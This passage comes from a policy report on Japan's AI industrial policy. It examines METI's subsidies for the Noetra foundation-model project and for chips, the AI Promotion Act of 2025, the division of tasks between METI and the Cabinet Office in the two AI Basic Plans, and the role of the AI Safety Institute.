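- ¥23.1 trillion for *vertical AI*, which means AI for a particular industry or type of work;
- ¥10.5 trillion for physical AI;
- ¥68.0 trillion for chips.

These projections combine public and private investment and total ¥101.6 trillion. They are not METI's budget, and the government has not promised to spend the money. *Japan puts JPY101.6 trillion AI chip push at heart of JPY370 trillion* (Yu, 2026) describes the total as part of a roadmap for the whole economy.

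At the FRONTia launch, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi gave a different total of ¥80 trillion for physical AI "including semiconductors". The projections for physical AI and chips add up to about that amount, but chips account for 87% of it.

### What the government means by "AI sovereignty"

The government presents much of this spending as a way to achieve *AI sovereignty*. The Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE BASIC PLAN* (2026) uses the term for a combination of autonomy and indispensability. Autonomy means that Japan can choose and run AI it trusts whenever it needs to, without relying too heavily on any one country or company. Indispensability means that other countries need Japanese products, such as chipmaking equipment and materials, enough to give Japan bargaining power.

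The government wants to divide the work with friendly countries rather than make everything from chips to applications at home. It wants to concentrate on greater autonomy in areas such as government, defence and critical infrastructure. GENAI, its own AI service for officials, is meant to let them choose between models from different suppliers.

By this definition, Japan can run a sovereign model on imported chips, as Noetra plans to do. But using 27,500 chips from one American company looks a lot like the heavy reliance on a single supplier that the government wants to avoid. Rapidus might reduce that reliance one day, but it makes chips to other companies' designs, so Japan would also need a competitive design of its own.

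### The case for the subsidies

NEDO's main argument is that Japanese developers depend on foreign models. They usually build their specialised models on foreign ones, so a foreign company's strategy or a foreign government's trade rules can limit what they make. NEDO says this dependence could even determine how much electricity Japanese AI uses, a serious matter for a country that imports most of its energy. The US government has already restricted a leading model. On the day METI announced the Noetra award, the American developer Anthropic said that the US Commerce Department had lifted export controls on its model Claude Fable 5. News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others* appeared alongside a report that Anthropic could resume offering the model.

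This is a good argument for having a fallback. A fallback only needs to be good enough to keep important services running, not to match the best foreign model. The argument therefore supports a cheaper and less ambitious project than one meant to catch up with the United States and China.

The second argument is market failure. In its plan, NEDO doubts that private Japanese companies could pay the chips' enormous upfront cost on their own. This version of the argument is weak because some Japanese companies have the money but expect a better return elsewhere. SoftBank's parent company, for example, had invested about $30 billion in OpenAI by the end of 2025. A stronger version is that private investors would spend too little on an open model because it would benefit thousands of manufacturers who never pay its developer. This justifies the subsidy only if those manufacturers use the model.

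The third argument is one METI has made before, about real data. NEDO expects physical AI to need data from Japanese factories, and wants a domestic model so that companies can use this data while keeping it safe. But METI found in 2016 that Japanese companies were reluctant to share data even with each other. Another carmaker may be as reluctant to give its production data to a company partly owned by Honda as to an American company.

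### The case against, and the results so far

One objection is that the subsidies are too small to matter. Noetra may receive $6.2 billion over five years, while Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent well over $300 billion on capital investment in 2025 alone. This objection is close to decisive if the aim is to build a general model that beats theirs. It is weaker for a model for factories and robots, where the right data could make up for some of the missing computing power, though Noetra's American and Chinese rivals are working on robots too.

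METI and its predecessor have had mixed results from supporting the chip and computer industries. In the late 1970s the predecessor organised a joint research project that helped Japanese companies catch up in memory chips. In the 1980s the predecessor spent more than ¥50 billion on the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers for logical reasoning, but cheaper general-purpose machines overtook them. Elpida, a memory-chip maker that received public capital in 2009, went bankrupt in 2012. More recently, METI subsidised TSMC's Kumamoto factory, which began mass production in 2024.

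The successes involved catching up with a known technology or paying a company that had already mastered it. Rapidus is riskier because it is a new company attempting one of the hardest manufacturing processes in the world. Noetra's risk is somewhere in between. Others have shown how to build large multimodal models, but these models keep improving, and one that would have been competitive in 2026 may not be in 2030.

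In its 2025 report, METI rejects both the old state-led industrial policy and the later policy of leaving companies alone, which it blames for decades of weak investment. It wants the state and companies to invest together. GENIAC fits this approach because every developer has to risk some of its own money. Noetra fits it less well because the state is paying for the research, although its 44 investors do have capital at stake.

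The subsidies also favour a few large companies. SoftBank has received cloud subsidies, helped to found Rapidus and leads Noetra's group, while Sony and NEC are investors in both Rapidus and Noetra. NEDO made this more likely by accepting only proposals for the whole model project, which a small company could hardly take on, but it gave extra points to bids in which smaller companies had an important role. NEDO's ownership of the model and the duty to share it should also spread the benefits, if the model is good enough that other companies want to use it.

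The subsidies have increased Japan's capacity to develop AI but have not closed its gap with other countries. NEDO's chairman, Tamotsu Saito, said at the FRONTia launch that Japan had made steady progress in computing power, skills and data over the previous two years. Matsuo, who now chairs the government's expert committee on AI strategy, agreed that Japan had made progress but said it still struggled to compete with the most advanced models. The second AI Basic Plan says that by 2025 Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in both AI use and private investment.

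The scores that developers advertise also come from comparisons with models weaker than the world's best. The GENIAC model from Matsuo's laboratory led only among Japanese models. In November 2026 Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up that took part in GENIAC's first cycle, released a model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Its average test score was higher than that of an Nvidia model four times its size, according to 日本時事新聞's *サカナAI、300億パラメータの「Namazu Small」 4倍規模のNVIDIAモデルも試験平均で上回る* (2026). That is impressive for a small model, but the Nvidia model was not among the world's best. Sakana also started from another of Nvidia's open models instead of training its own from scratch. METI is paying Noetra to end this kind of dependence.

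## METI's place under the AI Promotion Act of 2025

METI chose Noetra and funds it, but the Cabinet Office drafts the national AI plan that includes the project. This arrangement dates from the AI Promotion Act of 2025, Japan's first general law on AI, which made a headquarters under the prime minister responsible for coordination and does not mention METI.

### From reporting duties to a law without penalties

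While METI and MIC were merging their voluntary guidelines, politicians began to consider binding rules. In February 2024 a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) outlined a bill that would have required companies with advanced AI systems to notify and report to the government. The European Union and the United States were considering rules for advanced models. According to CSIS, the LDP's main worry was that others would criticise Japan for having inadequate laws if such a model caused serious trouble somewhere in the world.

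The bill that the government sent to parliament a year later contained no duty to notify or report. CSIS describes a shift abroad in early 2025 from AI safety towards innovation and national interest, visible at the Paris AI summit that February and in the policies of the second Trump administration. This gave a party that wanted to keep up with foreign regulation less reason to push for such duties. But the summit can't fully explain their absence, because in January the Cabinet Office was already briefing the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets government bills, on a draft law to promote AI research and use.

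The government said Japan needed a law because it was behind in developing and using AI and because many of its citizens were anxious about the technology, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（AI法）の概要*. The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) treats managing AI's risks as a way to promote its use, by calming the public so that more people will try it.

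Parliament passed the Act on 28 May 2025. CSIS says it took effect that day, but the Prime Minister's Office says it took effect on promulgation, 4 June, except for some provisions. One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026) notes that these were mainly the chapters on the national plan and the headquarters, which took effect on 1 September.

### What the Act does

The Act is a *basic law*, a law that sets out principles and directs the government to make a policy, but leaves most of the detail to other laws and plans. One Asia Lawyers points out that only one of its 28 articles, Article 7, places real duties on companies. Under that article, companies should try to use AI actively and must cooperate with the government's measures, but there is no penalty if they don't.

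Most of the Act's practical effect comes from four provisions, which Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025) gives in English:

- Article 13 tells the government to issue guidelines on the proper development and use of AI, in line with international norms.
- Article 16 tells it to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and to give companies and others guidance and advice based on what it finds.
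- Article 18 requires an AI Basic Plan. The headquarters drafts the plan and the cabinet approves it.
- Article 19 creates the AI Strategic Headquarters, and later articles set out its membership and powers.

Article 16 is the part of the Act closest to regulation. If a company's service imitated actors' voices without permission, for example, the government could investigate and advise the company to stop. The company could refuse without penalty under the Act, although the actors might still sue under other laws.

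In *今後のAI政策の進め方*, the Cabinet Office listed four studies that it would carry out itself, on how the main industries use AI, what leading developers do to make it safer, the latest technology, and cases of harm. The study of developers' safety measures partly overlaps with the reporting duty that the LDP proposed in 2024, but the government has to rely on companies' cooperation.

The prime minister chairs the headquarters. The chief cabinet secretary and a minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and every other minister is a member, so the METI minister has the same formal rank there as the justice or defence minister. Such a body can do little drafting itself. According to Cabinet Office minutes, it met for ten minutes on 19 December 2025 and adopted both the first AI Basic Plan and the Article 13 guidelines as proposed.

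Officials do the detailed work beforehand. The Act gives the headquarters' administrative work to the Cabinet Office, where the secretariat for science, technology and innovation handles it. An inter-ministry council, set up on 12 September 2025, discusses how to carry out the policy. The AI minister chairs the council, and the Cabinet Office supplies both deputies. Other ministries, the Imperial Household Agency and the commission that regulates casinos send ordinary members.

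### What METI gained, kept and lost

The Act gave METI no new powers, but METI kept its existing ones because its subsidies rest on other laws and on NEDO's budget. In the first AI Basic Plan, the government relies on one of those laws, the Economic Security Promotion Act, to encourage investment in AI infrastructure.

Cross-government councils had coordinated AI policy since 2016, so the Act did not take that job from METI. It gave this kind of central coordination a permanent legal basis.

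METI's main loss was its lead on rules for companies. According to CSIS, METI took charge of AI governance around 2021, when the debate moved from principles to practice. Articles 13 and 16 assign their tasks to "the national government" without naming a ministry, so METI could have kept that role. But the Cabinet Office took on the tasks in both articles and said it would clarify how the new guidelines related to the existing ones.

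Companies now have two layers of guidance. The headquarters' guidelines of 19 December 2025, which have a basis in the Act, are general, while the AI Guidelines for Business, which METI and MIC still publish, give the practical detail. In the second AI Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office expects other guidelines to be consistent with the headquarters' version. Neither set is binding. Article 7 may give the headquarters' guidelines slightly more weight, because companies have a duty to cooperate with government measures, but nobody can fine a company for ignoring them.

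METI and MIC's guidelines also have some influence through government purchasing. In May 2025 the Digital Agency, which runs the government's own IT policy, issued rules for buying generative AI. The rules apply the principles of the AI Guidelines for Business to procurement and contracts, as Yoshinaga (2025) explains in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*. METI's experts had proposed something similar in 2021.

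### Who does what in the two AI Basic Plans

The cabinet adopted a second AI Basic Plan on 14 July 2026, less than seven months after the first. Both plans list specific measures and name the ministries responsible for them. Where several ministries share a measure, a symbol marks the one that leads. The table below shows the number of assignments for each ministry. In each cell, the first number is for the December 2025 plan and the second is for the July 2026 plan.

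| Part of the plan | All measures | Measures that name METI | METI leads or acts alone | Cabinet Office leads or acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI | 15 → 18 | 3 → 4 | 2 → 3 | 6 → 7 |
| Developing AI | 17 → 26 | 13 → 20 | 3 → 6 | 9 → 13 |
| Governance | 12 → 17 | 7 → 9 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 7 |
| Adapting society | 19 → 19 | 11 → 10 | 3 → 1 | 14 → 16 |
| **Total** | **63 → 80** | **34 → 43** | **9 → 11** | **34 → 43** |

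The totals include one repeat in the first plan and two in the second. They also understate METI's involvement, because many measures end with "relevant ministries and agencies", which can include METI without naming it.

The overall balance hardly moved. In both plans METI leads or acts alone on about 14% of the measures and the Cabinet Office on about 54%. What changed was the kind of work METI leads, which is now more concentrated on industry. In the July plan METI has the lead or sole responsibility for:

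- bringing physical AI into businesses;
- helping small and regional companies adopt AI, and larger ones reorganise around it;
- AI chips;
- the supply of AI infrastructure, including electricity;
- the location of data centres;
- multimodal foundation models for physical AI;
- Japanese robot makers;
- software that cleans data and links it between organisations;
- international AI standards.

Each measure counts equally, though some are far larger than others. A review of workers' skills counts as much as the measure on foundation models, which is one sentence long but describes the work that METI is paying Noetra and AIST to do. In December, METI's only measure of its own on foundation models was about saving energy.

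The last item on the list is the only one in the governance part assigned to METI alone. METI takes part in a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) that writes technical standards for AI. Such standards can affect a Japanese exporter more than domestic guidelines do if foreign customers insist on them. The role is still narrower than METI's earlier one, when it wrote the government's main account of how to govern AI.

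The Cabinet Office leads almost all other governance work that directly concerns companies, including guidelines, studies of harm, and the review of the Act. The Cabinet Secretariat, which works directly for the prime minister and cabinet, leads work on cyberattacks that use AI, and METI is one of twelve bodies involved.

METI also lost the lead on civil liability, the question of who pays when AI causes damage. In December 2025 it led this work with four other bodies, including the justice ministry. By July 2026 the Cabinet Office had taken over, with a wider brief that covers AI agents, and the measure no longer names METI. This may have been a demotion, or METI may have finished its part of the work. Either way, METI will have less influence over one of the few AI policy questions that could cost companies money.

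### The AI Safety Institute

Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) evaluates AI models and develops methods for testing them. The government announced it a month after Britain and the United States set up similar institutes in 2023. It opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which belongs to METI.

AISI is therefore housed in a METI agency, but METI does not control its direction alone. In the first AI Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office led the work to strengthen AISI, and METI was the only other ministry named. The second plan added MIC. According to the Cabinet Office, one of its working groups discussed AISI's future at three meetings in early 2026.

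METI pays companies to build AI models, so it has an interest in those models looking good. A safety tester answering only to METI would be in an awkward position if Noetra's model did badly. Shared oversight reduces this conflict of interest, but three bodies can each leave a problem to the others.

In a December 2025 plan, the government promised to roughly double AISI's staff immediately. Its benchmark was Britain's AI Security Institute, which had about 200 people and a budget of about £100 million (¥20 billion). That budget is about 5% of what METI committed to the Noetra project for one year. The plan gives no figure for AISI's staff, so it is unclear how close doubling would bring it to the British institute.

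The July plan drops the promise to double and speaks only of expanding the staff by recruiting technical experts. AISI's duties, meanwhile, have grown. The government wants it to:

- evaluate the most capable models before they can threaten national security;
- collect information on their hacking abilities;
- share reports of incidents and weaknesses with other countries;
- write guidelines for the safe use of AI agents.

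It also calls for AISI's findings to lead to changes in ministries' own rules. The Act does not mention AISI or give it any right to inspect a model. AISI's access to the most advanced systems, nearly all of them foreign, will depend largely on what developers agree to.

### Does METI still steer AI policy?

Under the division of tasks, METI is now largely one ministry among several in AI governance, but not in industrial policy, where it has more measures of its own than before and controls the largest budgets.

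The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) divides the subject in much the same way and names the ministries responsible for each topic. It lists METI first or alone for five of the eight topics under "AI sovereignty", including physical AI, chips and computing power. Of the four topics on trust and coordination, METI is listed only for international rules, where it comes last.

METI's funding may also give it some influence over companies' behavior. Yoshinaga argues that Japanese companies follow voluntary guidelines partly because they fear losing government support. METI provides much of that support. This gives companies a reason to listen to METI, but it does not show that METI decides what the Cabinet Office writes.

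METI may play a larger role than is visible, because it and MIC lend staff to the Cabinet Office, and the METI officials on loan may be helping to write the plans that assign METI its work. In the CSIS paper, Ichikawa attributes the Cabinet Office's lack of AI expertise to Japanese officials normally spending their whole careers in government.

Ichikawa, however, presents the borrowing as a weakness of the Cabinet Office and does not claim that METI runs the policy through its staff on loan. There is good reason to doubt that it could, since the Act puts all the headquarters' staff under the prime minister's direction, and MIC, a rival ministry, lends staff too. At the ten-minute meeting in December, the MIC minister used his time to list MIC's own measures in the plan, including Japanese-language training data and methods for evaluating AI, both of which the plan also assigns in part to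 METI.

There is little direct evidence about who staffs the headquarters. Neither plan gives the size of its secretariat or the number of staff lent by METI. The LDP wants to more than double the secretariat's staff, which suggests that the party thinks it is too small. In July the government promised to strengthen the secretariat but gave no number. The secretariat is small and has a wide remit, so it probably still depends on borrowed experts, as Ichikawa described in June 2025, before the headquarters existed.

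The plans' ideas resemble METI's, though this is a less direct test of its influence. The second plan calls for "responsible agile governance", a version of the model that METI's study group developed. It also emphasises data from factories and other workplaces and calls for organisations to share it, as METI did in 2016. METI still seems to influence how the government thinks about AI, although it no longer leads on the rules.

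But the LDP had already used "responsible agile governance" in its white paper that April, along with "AI sovereignty" and other terms that appear in the July plan. It had also called for a team to drive the adoption of AI across ministries, an AI summit in Japan, and stronger use of Article 16. The government adopted a version of each. The ruling party may therefore have shaped the second plan as much as any ministry did. METI also had input into the party's work, since ministry officials briefed the LDP's AI subcommittee on domestic models, physical AI, data centres and self-driving cars.

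Authority still overlaps under the new structure. Ichikawa warned that the headquarters might create new divisions within the government. The July plan adds an AI and digital reform team in the Cabinet Secretariat to coordinate across ministries, while the headquarters remains responsible for overall coordination. A company with a question about AI rules could now reasonably approach the Cabinet Office, the Cabinet Secretariat, the Digital Agency, MIC or METI.

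The Act may change. The LDP says the government should stop waiting for a serious accident before starting work on legislation, and in July the government committed to reviewing the Act continuously, with the Cabinet Office in the lead. If the review brings back the reporting duties that the LDP proposed in 2024, they could apply to developers that METI funds.
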